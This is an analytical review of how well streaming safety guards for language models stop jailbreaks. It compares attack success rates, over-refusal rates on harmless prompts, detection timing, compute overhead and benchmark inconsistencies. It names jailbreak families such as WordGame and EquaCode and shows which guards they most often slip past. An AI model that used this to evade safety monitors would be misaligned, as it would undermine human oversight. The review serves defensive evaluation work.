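Wang and colleagues don't report an ASR without a guard, so the table doesn't directly show what share of successful attacks each guard stopped. The undefended rate could be below 100% even with refusals removed, because a model can go along with a jailbreak and still write nothing dangerous. A guard that only blocks answers can't make an attack succeed, so apart from errors by the judge, the undefended rate must be at least as high as the highest rate with any guard.

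This narrows the answer considerably for some attacks. With GPT-4o, between 81.19% and 100% of the ReNeLLM attacks would have succeeded without a guard, and 11.49% succeeded with the small Qwen3Guard-Stream. The share it stopped is

1 − (ASR with the guard / ASR without it),

which lies between 86% and 89%. For EquaCode, the same calculation gives 91% to 96%, and for WordGame 50% to 64%. DeepInception's range, 51% to 83%, is too wide to be much use. FreoStream stopped between 63% and 73% of the WordGame attacks, a real improvement, but it still missed more than a quarter of them.

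The detection rate also varied with the protected model. The small Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 85% to 87% of the successful WordGame attacks on DeepSeek-R1, a far higher share than for GPT-4o. This may be because DeepSeek-R1 stated the harmful content more openly, making it easier to detect. GPT-4o's set may also contain harder cases, since the test included only requests that each model didn't refuse, which left 394 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and 157 from GPT-4o.

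The averages in the table give each attack set equal weight, although GPT-4o's EquaCode set has more than three times as many answers as its WordGame set. If every answer counted equally, the ASR with GPT-4o would be about 12% for the small Qwen3Guard-Stream and 9% for FreoStream. These figures are noticeably lower than those in the table, but the ranking is the same. Neither way of averaging estimates how often attacks would succeed in real use, because nobody knows how common each attack is.

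The judging may also have affected the WordGame results. According to the paper, GPT-5 judged whether the answer satisfied the intent of the attack, but the printed instructions for the judge contain only the answer, not the request. If an answer refers to something dangerous by a code word, a judge without the request could easily call it harmless. The true ASR would then be higher than reported for all guards.

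### Why did the larger guard do worse?

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream let through more attacks than the 0.6-billion-parameter version. For GPT-4o, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 23.95% with the larger guard and 17.18% with the smaller one. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 15.93% and 8.60%. The larger guard did much worse on EquaCode, which accounts for most of the gap with GPT-4o and nearly all of it with DeepSeek-R1. Without EquaCode, the DeepSeek-R1 averages would be 11.2% with the larger guard and 10.9% with the smaller one. The larger guard also did worse on ReNeLLM, but slightly better on DeepInception and WordGame with both protected models.

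The smaller guard probably caught more jailbreaks partly because it blocks more of everything. In the same paper, it also refused far more harmless requests than the larger guard, so it may have a lower threshold for calling text unsafe. An operator could get a similar effect from the larger guard by making it stricter. Wang and colleagues don't state whether they counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. If they didn't, the larger guard may have been credited with fewer catches because it used that label more often.

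This can't fully explain the EquaCode result, because an ASR of 30.03% against 1.65% is a very large difference for two guards with the same training method. The larger guard may classify equations and code as harmless technical material, while the smaller one reacts to the dangerous words in them. Confirming this would require the individual answers, which the paper doesn't show.

The figures for the larger guard are also less reliable than the others. In a separate comparison of larger versions, the paper gives it an average ASR of 17.88%, which matches neither 23.95% nor 15.93%. The paper doesn't name the protected model in that comparison. If it was GPT-4o, the two sizes did about equally well. Some of the larger guard's percentages also don't fit the listed numbers of answers. For example, the paper reports 22.01% with GPT-4o, but 111 successes out of 505 would give 21.98% and 112 would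 give 22.18%. The team may have tested this guard on a slightly different set of answers.

In the separate comparison, the 4-billion-parameter version had an attack success rate of 27.71%, so there is no steady trend with size. After FreoStream's training, the rate fell to 12.97% for the 4-billion-parameter version and 7.90% for the largest. The larger models can evidently learn to recognize these attacks, so the original results are weak evidence for choosing a small guard.

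### What FreoStream's two parts contribute

The next table shows the separate effects of FreoStream's two parts: the extra training of its token guard and the verifier that can cancel an alarm. The figures are average attack success rates (ASR).

| System | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard-Stream | 17.18% | 8.60% |
| With the verifier only | 17.10% | 8.73% |
| With the extra training only | 12.03% | 6.46% |
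| With both (FreoStream) | 12.51% | 6.35% |

The extra training accounts for essentially all of the improvement. In two of the four comparisons, the ASR was slightly lower with the verifier than without it, even though the verifier can only cancel alarms and so shouldn't be able to lower the ASR. The judge may have given different verdicts on the same answer, or the token guard may have differed between runs.

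These impossible differences give a rough idea of the noise. On DeepSeek-R1's DeepInception answers, adding the verifier to the retrained guard appeared to reduce successful attacks from 19 to 17. With GPT-4o, the verifier appeared to raise the attack success rate by half a percentage point, entirely because of three more successes on WordGame (43 instead of 40). That difference is too close to the noise to show that the verifier lets more attacks through. It does suggest that the verifier rarely cancels a correct alarm on these attacks, which was the main danger of allowing it to cancel alarms.

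It is harder to tell whether the training would help against new attacks, because the training data included two of the four attack methods in the test. Of the 6,240 training examples, 1,000 came from ReNeLLM and 900 from DeepInception. The training data may also share some requests with the test. The paper's appendix lists a dataset called AdvBench among the training sources, although it cites a different publication for it than for the test set.

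FreoStream also stopped more attacks that used unfamiliar methods. With GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 164 to 123 when FreoStream replaced the original guard. Of the 41 prevented attacks, 18 used the familiar methods, ReNeLLM and DeepInception, and 23 used the unfamiliar ones, EquaCode and WordGame. With DeepSeek-R1, 16 of the 25 prevented attacks used the unfamiliar methods. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and WordGame alone accounts for 28 of the 66 prevented attacks across both models.

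The training labels came from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which did worse than its small student did even before training. Wang and colleagues kept only answers that the larger guard had flagged, so the student was not trained on any answers the larger guard had missed.

### Prompt or answer: which side catches more?

Wang and colleagues also tested two full-response guards on the prompt alone and on the prompt with the finished answer. All the guards in this table have 0.6 billion parameters, and the figures are again average ASR.

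| Guard | What it judges | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, full-response | Prompt only | 55.70% | 60.68% |
| Qwen3Guard, full-response | Prompt and finished answer | 30.27% | 16.32% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Prompt only | 24.64% | 23.46% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Prompt and finished answer | 22.06% | 11.66% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Answer, token by token | 17.18% | 8.60% |
| FreoStream | Answer, token by token | 12.51% | 6.35% |

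Reading the answer lowered the average attack success rate in every case, but by very different amounts. It helped Qwen3Guard a lot because that guard missed most of the disguised prompts. YuFeng-XGuard, which writes out its reasoning, was already much better on prompts and improved by only 2.6 points with GPT-4o. On the ReNeLLM set, reading the answer made YuFeng-XGuard slightly worse.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard let through about half as many attacks as the full-response version of the same size, even though it had to classify unfinished text. A streaming guard can raise an alarm at every token, and on a set of mostly harmful answers, most extra alarms are correct. On harmless requests, extra alarms are errors, and the small streaming guard did block more of these requests than the full-response version.

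None of these tests measures how well a streaming guard works when it checks both prompts and answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream has a separate classification head for prompts, but Wang and colleagues tested only its verdicts on answers. If the prompt head caught any attacks that the answer head missed, the combined ASR would be lower than 17.18%.

*PGuard* includes a small test in which one streaming guard, also called PGuard, judged both prompts and answers. The protected model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-Flash, answered jailbreak prompts from S-Eval. PGuard flagged 100% of the harmful prompts and 86.36% of the harmful answers. The paper gives only percentages, but they all fit a test with 40 harmful prompts and 22 harmful answers, in which PGuard caught 19 of the answers. Multiples of these counts would fit equally well. If the smallest counts are right, the 95% confidence interval for recall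 on answers runs from about 65% to 97%.

If each prompt received one answer, those counts also mean the model responded safely to at least 18 of the 40 harmful prompts. The recall on prompts therefore includes many attacks that would have failed anyway, while the recall on answers covers only attacks that drew a harmful answer.

The same test includes safe items, since PGuard's precision was below 100%. Assuming the smallest possible counts, PGuard raised two false alarms on prompts and one on answers, while YuFeng-XGuard raised four and two. Both guards caught the same number of harmful items, so PGuard did better here, although YuFeng-XGuard led clearly on the larger comparison of S-Eval jailbreaks. When YuFeng-XGuard reviewed PGuard's alarms, the total number of false alarms fell from three to one. The paper presents this as evidence that the two guards complement each other, but a difference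 of two false alarms is very weak evidence.

### Tests that mix jailbreaks with ordinary requests

Other streaming guards have been tested on sets that include jailbreaks, but the papers don't report results for the jailbreaks separately. WildGuard's test set would allow this because each prompt is labeled plain or adversarial. Using those labels, WildGuard's developers found that Llama Guard's F1 on adversarial prompts was less than half its F1 on plain ones, a weakness that a combined score would have partly hidden.

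*PGuard* reports only a combined score for jailbreaks and other prompts from WildGuard's data. Qwen3Guard-Stream has an F1 of 0.871, PGuard's best version 0.860 and NExT-Guard 0.782. PGuard scores lower than Qwen3Guard-Stream on these mixed prompts but 9.2 points higher on S-Eval's jailbreaks, so a guard's score on mixed prompts does not reliably predict its score on jailbreaks.

Yu and colleagues measured how many of 284 harmful WildGuardTest answers each guard had flagged by the sixth sentence. SentGuard flagged 94.37% (268 answers) and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 67.25% (191). WildGuard, which they reran on each longer prefix of the answer, flagged 78.52%. The two streaming guards had almost the same rate of false alarms on safe answers, so SentGuard didn't get its lead just by flagging more text. It's still unclear how much of the lead comes from answers to jailbreaks,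 because Yu and colleagues combine the results for plain and adversarial prompts.

Wei and colleagues tested ADTGuard with Qwen3-8B as the protected model, using answers that the Kelp team had collected for prompts from S-Eval and WildGuard. Based on the paper's error counts, ADTGuard caught 502 of 533 harmful answers to the S-Eval prompts, or 94.2%. Its streaming F1 was 93.57 on the S-Eval prompts and 85.87 on the WildGuard prompts.

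All the guards in that comparison did worse on the WildGuard prompts than on the S-Eval ones. The F1 score of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which the team had fine-tuned on the same data, fell from 92.78 to 80.82, and Kelp's fell from 88.33 to 60.12. WildGuard's adversarial prompts may explain part of the drop. But F1 also depends on the share of harmful answers, which can differ between the two sets, so the drop doesn't measure how hard jailbreaks are to detect.

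ADTGuard scored similarly with the other two protected models, at 93.10 and 93.51 on the S-Eval prompts and 83.59 and 82.45 on the WildGuard prompts. Kelp's scores varied more, from 60.12 with Qwen3-8B to 72.95 with Llama-3.1-8B on the WildGuard prompts. The scores that the Kelp team reported on WildGuard's prompts were all higher.

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard specifically on jailbreaks, and it stopped 95% of attacks on average. This is the highest response-side average among the published figures, but the tests used different attacks and generally older and smaller models than the tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the result doesn't show that TrajGuard beats FreoStream.

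### Which numbers can be compared?

Guards can be ranked only within a row of the following table, because those guards were tested on the same items and scored with the same measure. The last column marks the rows where the figures are too close or too few to rank the guards.

| Source | Test | Side and measure | Protected model | Results | Can the guards be ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PGuard* | StrongREJECT | Prompts, F1 | Various | All guards 0.970 to 1.000 | No, nearly all are at the ceiling |
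| *PGuard* | S-Eval jailbreaks | Prompts, F1 | Various | YuFeng-XGuard 0.944; PGuard 0.896; Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.804; NExT-Guard 0.771; SIREN 0.396 | Yes, but the top two share developers with the test |
| *PGuard* | S-Eval jailbreaks, small test | Prompts and answers, recall | Qwen3.5-Flash | PGuard and YuFeng-XGuard both 100% on prompts, 86.4% on answers | No, probably too few items |
| Wang and colleagues | Four attack sets | Answers, ASR (lower is better) | GPT-4o | FreoStream 12.5%; Qwen3Guard-Stream 17.2% (0.6 billion) and 24.0% (8 billion) | Yes, except that the 8-billion figure is doubtful |
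| Wang and colleagues | Four attack sets | Answers, ASR (lower is better) | DeepSeek-R1 | FreoStream 6.4%; Qwen3Guard-Stream 8.6% (0.6 billion) and 15.9% (8 billion) | Yes, with the same exception |
| Yu and colleagues | WildGuardTest, mixed prompts | Answers, share flagged within six sentences | None, stored answers | SentGuard 94.4%; Qwen3Guard-Stream 67.3% | Yes, but not for jailbreaks alone |
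| Wei and colleagues | S-Eval, Kelp team's answers | Answers, streaming F1 | Qwen3-8B | ADTGuard 93.6; Qwen3Guard-Stream 92.8; Kelp 88.3; SentGuard 82.9 | Yes, but not for jailbreaks alone; the top two are very close |
| Wei and colleagues | WildGuard, Kelp team's answers | Answers, streaming F1 | Qwen3-8B | ADTGuard 85.9; Qwen3Guard-Stream 80.8; SentGuard 74.9; Kelp 60.1 | Yes, but not for jailbreaks alone |
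| Liu and colleagues | Jailbreak attacks | Answers, share of attacks stopped | Four open models | TrajGuard 95% | Not against guards in other rows |

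## Do they stop harmful answers in time, and at what cost?

In published timing tests, streaming guards flag about nine in ten harmful answers by the end of the first harmful sentence. But these tests contain no harmless answers, so a guard could get a perfect score by flagging everything. On harmless text, false-alarm rates range from about 0.1% to more than 50%, depending on the guard and the test set. A well-built native guard slows the protected model by a few percent, while a large external guard may need nearly as much computation as the model itself.

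### Finding the first unsafe sentence

To measure how quickly Qwen3Guard-Stream catches harmful answers, the Qwen team needed to know where each answer became unsafe. People often disagree about the exact token, so the team split the answers into sentences and asked annotators to mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence. It then dropped the answers on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 813 ordinary answers and 569 that included a reasoning trace. Removing these unclear cases probably made the test easier.

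In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the guard's first flag on the ordinary answers fell within the marked sentence nearly 86% of the time. The other 14% combines early flags, late flags and complete misses.

For the answers with reasoning traces, the Qwen team instead reports how often the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens, which was in 66.8% of cases. The guard flagged the other 189 or so answers later or not at all. The team doesn't say whether it counted the 128 tokens from the start of the text or from the start of the marked sentence. If it counted from the start of the text, some of the later flags may have been on time, because a trace can stay harmless for hundreds of tokens. If it counted from the marked sentence, a flag at token 128 would come roughly 100 words into the harmful passage.

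Kavumba and colleagues scored the 813 ordinary answers differently, counting a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence and late if it came afterward. They used the end of the sentence as the cutoff because a harmful sentence often opens with neutral words. The table shows their results, with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. The last column gives each guard's false-positive rate on harmless XSTest answers.

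| Guard | Parameters | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6 billion | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard on Gemma 3 | 0.3 billion | 91.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| StreamGuard on Llama 3 | 1 billion | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
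| StreamGuard on Llama 3 | 3 billion | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| StreamGuard on Llama 3 | 8 billion | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Among the 8-billion-parameter guards, StreamGuard caught about 22 more harmful answers on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream and missed about 24 fewer. Both guards rarely caught an answer late, and most of their failures were complete misses.

"On time" is a generous standard. It includes cases where a guard flags the answer at the last word of the marked sentence, when the user may already have read the whole sentence, including the harmful part. A flag on the second token of the answer also counts as on time, even if the harm comes much later.

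### Why flagging everything would win

All 813 answers are unsafe, and Kavumba and colleagues note that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. A guard that flagged every answer immediately would catch all of them on time. On the Qwen team's stricter measure, which requires the flag to fall inside the marked sentence, it would still score about 91%, better than the 86% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

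The smallest StreamGuard, a Gemma version with 0.3 billion parameters, did better on the timing test than the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream. It was on time more often and missed fewer harmful answers. But it also stopped 11.6% of the harmless XSTest answers, two and a half times as many as Qwen3Guard-Stream, and its average F1 on ordinary answer sets was 5 points lower.

Kavumba and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed how they built StreamGuard's training targets. The version trained on the highest rollout score stopped more harmless answers than the main version, and it stopped 95.1% of harmful answers on time. The version trained on the lowest score stopped slightly fewer harmless answers, but only 82.5% of harmful ones on time. The timing test therefore partly measures how readily a guard flags text.

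StreamGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream at 8 billion parameters is more convincing, because the two had almost the same false-positive rate on XSTest. The comparison still shows little about harm that starts late in an answer, since only about 73 of the 813 answers have any text before the marked sentence.

Comparing the two scoring methods gives an estimate of how often Qwen3Guard-Stream flags answers too soon. Kavumba and colleagues count a flag before the marked sentence as on time, while the Qwen team doesn't count it as a hit. The on-time rate was 2 to 5 points higher than the Qwen team's hit rate, depending on the guard's size, which suggests 20 to 40 early flags. If so, the guard fired too soon in roughly a quarter to a half of the answers where it could have. The estimate is rough because the Qwen team doesn't say which size or mode it timed.

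A better test would include harmless answers and many more answers that turn harmful halfway through. Testers could then set each guard's threshold to give the same false-positive rate before comparing how early the guards fire.

### Early flags and missed answers

The PGuard team ran unsafe answers from its test sets through the versions of PGuard that have memory, and recorded the first token at which the risk score crossed a threshold. Of the detected answers, 86.3% were flagged within the first tenth of their length and 92.3% within the first fifth.

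These percentages cover only the unsafe answers that PGuard detected. If it detected 80% of unsafe answers, for example, it would have flagged 69% of all unsafe answers (0.80 × 0.863) within the first tenth.

Leaving out the misses can also make a worse guard look better. Suppose guard A catches 50 of 100 unsafe answers, all within the first tenth of the answer. Guard B catches the same 50 just as early, plus 40 more at the halfway point. Guard A makes 100% of its detections in the first tenth and guard B only 56%, although guard B is more useful.

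The PGuard team also didn't mark where the harm began. If an answer opens with harmless background and turns dangerous halfway through, a flag in the first tenth could be a good prediction or a false alarm that happened to come before real harm. Either would count as an early detection in the test.

PGuard's timing and accuracy results also come from different settings. The team used the score at every token for the timing test but only at every tenth token for the classification tests. Checking every token catches harm sooner but gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. When the guard checks only every tenth token, a harmful passage could continue for up to nine more tokens before the next check.

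### False alarms on requests that look dangerous

Wang and colleagues tested for false alarms on four sets of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. They used GPT-4o to generate the answers and GPT-5 to judge whether the guarded system had wrongly refused. The table gives the over-refusal rates.

| Guard | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | MorBench | OverBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
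| Qwen3Guard, full-response, 0.6 billion | 31.37% | 14.00% | 6.72% | 16.28% | 17.09% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion | 49.86% | 17.64% | 14.60% | 31.38% | 28.37% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 22.66% | 10.83% | 1.99% | 10.16% | 11.41% |
| FreoStream, 0.6 billion | 11.56% | 9.12% | 1.47% | 6.64% | 7.20% |
| FreoStream without the verifier | 50.42% | 18.49% | 14.92% | 30.99% | 28.71% |
| FreoStream without the extra training | 11.66% | 9.73% | 1.47% | 5.59% | 7.11% |

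The small streaming version of Qwen3Guard had a higher over-refusal rate than the small full-response version on all four sets because it flagged responses frequently. This also helped it detect jailbreaks.

FreoStream's verifier accounts for all of its improvement in over-refusal. The extra training barely affected over-refusal but accounted for nearly all of the improvement against jailbreaks, so the system needs both parts.

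FreoStream cut over-refusal by three quarters compared with the small guard it started from. The difference was smaller compared with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which had an over-refusal rate of 11.41% to FreoStream's 7.20%, and more than half of that difference came from OR-Bench. An operator could get much of the reduction by using the larger guard, though that guard also let through more jailbreaks in the same paper.

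GPT-4o may have made some of the refusals itself. The paper's table has no row for GPT-4o without a guard, but a guard can only add refusals, so the model's own rate can't be much higher than the lowest rate with any guard. The lowest rates on the four sets average 6.6%, so FreoStream may have added from 0.6 to 7.2 percentage points, while the small Qwen3Guard-Stream added at least 21.8.

### False alarms in ordinary traffic

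The four sets that Wang and colleagues used contain deliberately difficult prompts, so a rate of 28% on them doesn't mean a guard would block 28% of normal use. The PGuard team tested both difficult requests, from XSTest and OR-Bench, and ordinary ones, from WildChat and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The next table gives the average share that each guard flagged in each pair of sets. The three PGuard versions used Qwen3-8B as the protected model.

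| Guard | Difficult prompts | Difficult answers | Ordinary prompts | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, full-response (8 billion) | 10.29% | 1.63% | 6.73% | 2.20% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8 billion) | 7.48% | 0.45% | 5.17% | 1.03% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8 billion) | 3.97% | 0.98% | 5.28% | 2.16% |
| SCM (7 billion) | | 6.24% | | 5.27% |
| NExT-Guard | 17.38% | 44.13% | 2.79% | 4.27% |
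| PGuard, stateless | 15.35% | 7.10% | 4.46% | 2.80% |
| PGuard, recurrent | 14.80% | 4.50% | 3.69% | 2.39% |
| PGuard, moving-average | 6.12% | 4.48% | 3.83% | 2.32% |

The best version of PGuard's guard, which used Qwen3.5-9B, flagged 4.20% of difficult answers, about nine times the rate for Qwen3Guard-Stream, although *PGuard* emphasizes that its guard had the lowest rate among native guards. Most of the difference came from OR-Bench, where PGuard's versions flagged 6.5% to 12.3% of the harmless answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.13%.

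PGuard raised fewer false alarms than Qwen3Guard-Stream on ordinary prompts but more on ordinary answers. A system that checks both prompts and answers would have false alarms from both checks. On WildChat, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 9.95% of prompts and 1.94% of answers, so blocking on either flag would stop between 9.95% and 11.89% of the conversations.

NExT-Guard's 44.13% is by far the worst result, and it flagged 58.40% of the harmless XSTest answers. A different threshold might lower these figures, but NExT-Guard would then probably miss more harmful answers.

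The averages for ordinary text also combine two very different results. PGuard's moving-average version flagged 0.21% of Alpaca answers but 4.43% of WildChat answers. The PGuard team treats WildChat as benign traffic, but people ask real chatbots for harmful things, so some of these flags may be correct. The WildChat figure may therefore overstate the false-positive rate, while the Alpaca figure is probably lower than a real service would see.

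False alarms were rarer in conversations about images. With Qwen3.5-9B, PGuard flagged 0.11% to 0.60% of ordinary image prompts on average, and 0.07% to 0.18% of the answers.

### What a 3% block rate means

If a service received a million harmless requests a day and its guard blocked 3% of the answers, slightly more than PGuard flagged in ordinary text, it would wrongly block 30,000 answers a day. If the errors were independent, someone who sent 20 requests a day would have a 46% chance of at least one wrong block each day. But false alarms cluster around certain subjects, so a nurse who asks about overdoses might see them often while most users rarely do.

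Suppose the same service also produces 1,000 harmful answers a day and the guard stops 900 of them. Only 2.9% of the 30,900 blocked answers would then be harmful. If people reviewed every block at a minute each, the reviews would take 515 hours a day.

A second automated check can reduce this burden. With the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-Flash as the protected model, PGuard flagged 0.215% of Alpaca answers. When YuFeng-XGuard reviewed the flagged answers, the block rate fell to 0.056%, or 16 answers. At a million harmless requests a day, wrong blocks would fall from 2,150 to 560, and YuFeng-XGuard, the slower guard, would read only the 2,150 flagged answers. However, real requests are likely to cause more alarms than Alpaca's.

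### Rereading the answer or reading each token once

An operator can avoid a streaming guard altogether by rerunning a full-response guard on the unfinished answer, as the Qwen team did after every 32 tokens. If an answer has n chunks of that size, the guard processes

32 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 16n(n + 1)

tokens of answer text in total, compared with 32n for a streaming guard. The ratio is (n + 1)/2, so a 3,200-token answer with a long reasoning trace needs 50.5 times as much reading.

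The Qwen team's measurements fit this pattern. Qwen3Guard-Stream's processing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while the full-response version's time grew much faster. The team gives only relative times, so we can't tell from them how many milliseconds a user would wait.

The difference may be smaller in a carefully built product, because serving software can often reuse computation for text it has already processed. The full-response guard would still have to generate a new verdict at every check, whereas the streaming guard gets its verdict from a small output layer. Harmful text at the start of a chunk would also go unchecked until the chunk was complete.

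### Can an external guard keep up?

Kavumba and colleagues ran StreamGuard in parallel with the protected model and compared their speeds. They used NVIDIA H100 processors and measured 1,024 tokens of generation after an initial 1,024, averaging over 100 runs. Their main measure is the ratio

ρ = guard's time per decision / model's time per token

If ρ, the guard's time per token divided by the model's, is below 1, the guard reaches a verdict on each token before the next one is ready. If ρ is higher, about ⌈ρ⌉ − 1 extra tokens get through, where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up. For example, if the guard takes 25 milliseconds per token and the model takes 10, ρ is 2.5 and two extra tokens get through. This assumes the guard can process several waiting tokens at once. If it had to process them one at a time, it would fall further behind with each token.

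| StreamGuard version | Time per decision | ρ with Llama 3 8B (9.8 ms per token) | ρ with Llama 3 70B (99.2 ms per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.3 billion | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 |

All versions of the guard kept up with both models on average. The 8-billion-parameter version had almost no time to spare when running alongside a model of its own size, so an occasional slow decision could let an extra token through.

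A guard that keeps up with the model can still need a lot of computation. In these tests, the largest StreamGuard used nearly as much processor time per token as the 8-billion-parameter model it protected, so guarding every answer would almost double the computation. It would add only about 5% for the 70-billion-parameter model, which ran on two processors. The PGuard paper reports that running a second large guard model on the same hardware could raise total computation to as much as 2.7 times that of the protected model alone.

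FreoStream's verifier adds another kind of delay, because the protected model keeps generating text while the verifier reasons. Kavumba and colleagues measured 4.3 milliseconds per token for a guard built on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, the same size as FreoStream's. At that speed, the verifier would take about 4.4 seconds to generate its maximum of 1,024 tokens, and Llama 3 8B could generate roughly 450 more tokens in that time. Most verdicts should be shorter, but even a 200-token verdict would allow almost 90 extra tokens. To keep the user from seeing that text, an operator would have to hold it back until the verifier finished.

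### The overhead of native guards

Native guards do much less computation. Kelp and ADTGuard are each around 0.2% of the size of Qwen3-8B, so both would add almost no delay if speed depended only on the amount of arithmetic.

PGuard's measurements show that a small guard can slow a model more than its size suggests. Before optimization, the stateless version reduced the throughput of three Qwen models by 2.4% to 3.7%, although its weights take up well under 1% of the memory that the smallest of those models needs. The versions with memory reduced throughput by 3.3% to 5.3%. Much of the delay came from starting many tiny operations on the processor and from pausing the model while the system copied out the risk scores.

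The team then changed PGuard to run its classifiers only at selected tokens, though it still updates its memory at every token. The system now copies out the scores while the model continues to work. The team also combined the calculations for PGuard's nine classifiers, which reduced 18 matrix multiplications to two. For the recurrent version, changing how the system copied the scores helped most, cutting the loss of output on the smallest model from 2.94% to 1.16%.

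The next table shows the results for each model's best combination of optimizations, with prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and answers of 512 tokens. Throughput is the number of tokens the system produces per second.

| Protected model | Throughput lost, stateless | Throughput lost, moving-average | Throughput lost, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 1.07% to 1.73% | 1.76% to 1.87% | 1.28% to 1.55% |
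| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | −0.88% to 0.82% | 1.19% to 1.86% | 1.91% to 2.89% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 0.82% to 1.18% | 2.11% to 2.26% | 1.41% to 1.65% |

The paper's headline figure of 0.82% to 2.26% covers all three versions on the largest model. Across all the tests, the wait for the first token grew by at most 3.56%, and the time for each later token by at most 3.07%. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 3.07% increase would add about a third of a second to a 512-token answer that would otherwise take about ten seconds, a delay few users would notice.

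Speed differences of less than a percentage point between versions mean little. In one test, the 35-billion-parameter model appeared to run 0.88% faster with the guard than without it, which must be measurement noise. The paper reports the recurrent version's slowdown on the largest model as 1.65% in one table and 0.92% in another, for prompts and answers of the same length.

These figures may also understate the guard's overhead. The moving-average version needed up to 2.7 gigabytes of working memory per processor, and the team limited both stateful versions to 80% of the processor's memory, compared with 90% for the stateless one. The team applied the same limit to the unguarded model in each comparison. An operator without a guard could use the higher limit and might be able to serve more users at once, which the comparison doesn't count.

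The tests also involved only eight simultaneous requests. In a separate test on fully loaded hardware, PGuard's recurrent version raised the cost of serving text by 3.6%, and its moving-average version raised the cost of serving images by 1.9%. The older native guards in that test added 4% to 18%.

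## Why does the same guard score differently from one paper to the next?

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream has an F1 of 64.6 on SafeRLHF in one paper and 93.0 in another, both in strict mode. The largest gaps come from the test data, because two teams can use the same dataset name for different sets of answers. Smaller gaps come from how a team chose the guard's mode or threshold, and a few have no published explanation.

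### One name, two test sets

*PGuard* re-ran four guards that *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also scores. One is PolyGuard, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 17 languages. The table covers the five answer sets that both papers name. Each cell gives the F1 from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, then the F1 from the *PGuard* re-run, both out of 100.

| Answer set | Qwen3Guard-Stream (8 billion) | Qwen3Guard, full-response (8 billion) | WildGuard | PolyGuard |
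|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 85.9, 85.1 | 86.6, 86.5 | 84.4, 84.1 | 79.5, 80.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.6, 82.7 | 86.1, 86.3 | 83.2, 83.8 | 81.9, 82.4 |
| WildGuard's test set | 77.0, 74.6 | 78.9, 78.1 | 75.4, 72.1 | 77.9, 76.4 |
| XSTest | 87.5, 89.0 | 92.1, 82.7 | 94.7, 91.2 | 63.4, 34.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.6, 93.0 | 70.5, 90.9 | 64.2, 92.5 | 63.3, 89.4 |

The two papers agree to within a point on BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, so the PGuard team evidently ran the guards correctly. On SafeRLHF, however, all four guards gained between 20 and 28 points. A wrong setting might distort one guard's score, but it wouldn't raise the scores of four guards from different developers by similar amounts, so the test must have changed.

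It also changed a lot. F1 fixes the number of errors (misses plus false alarms) for each harmful answer that a guard catches:

errors per catch = 2 × (1 − F1) / F1

At 64.6, Qwen3Guard-Stream made 11 errors for every 10 harmful answers it caught. At 93.0, it made 1.5.

A difference in the share of harmful answers between the two versions probably can't explain this alone. An F1 of 93.0 requires a recall of at least 87%. If the guard's recall was as high on the other version and half of those answers were harmful, it would have had to flag more than 80% of the harmless ones to score only 64.6. It seems more likely that the labels differ. SafeRLHF is based on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, so testers may have derived the "harmful" and "harmless" labels from it in different ways.

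*PGuard* follows the evaluation settings of WildGuard and Qwen3Guard but doesn't name the SafeRLHF split or give its size. Yu and colleagues reported SafeRLHF scores of 93.2 for the full-response Qwen3Guard and 92.3 for WildGuard, which are close to those in *PGuard*. At least two versions of the test therefore seem to be in use.

This does not make either of Qwen3Guard-Stream's scores wrong, and guards tested on the same version can still be compared. Kavumba and colleagues used WildGuard's splits and took Qwen3Guard's scores from the Qwen team, so it is reasonable to compare StreamGuard's 69.2 with Qwen3Guard's 64.6.

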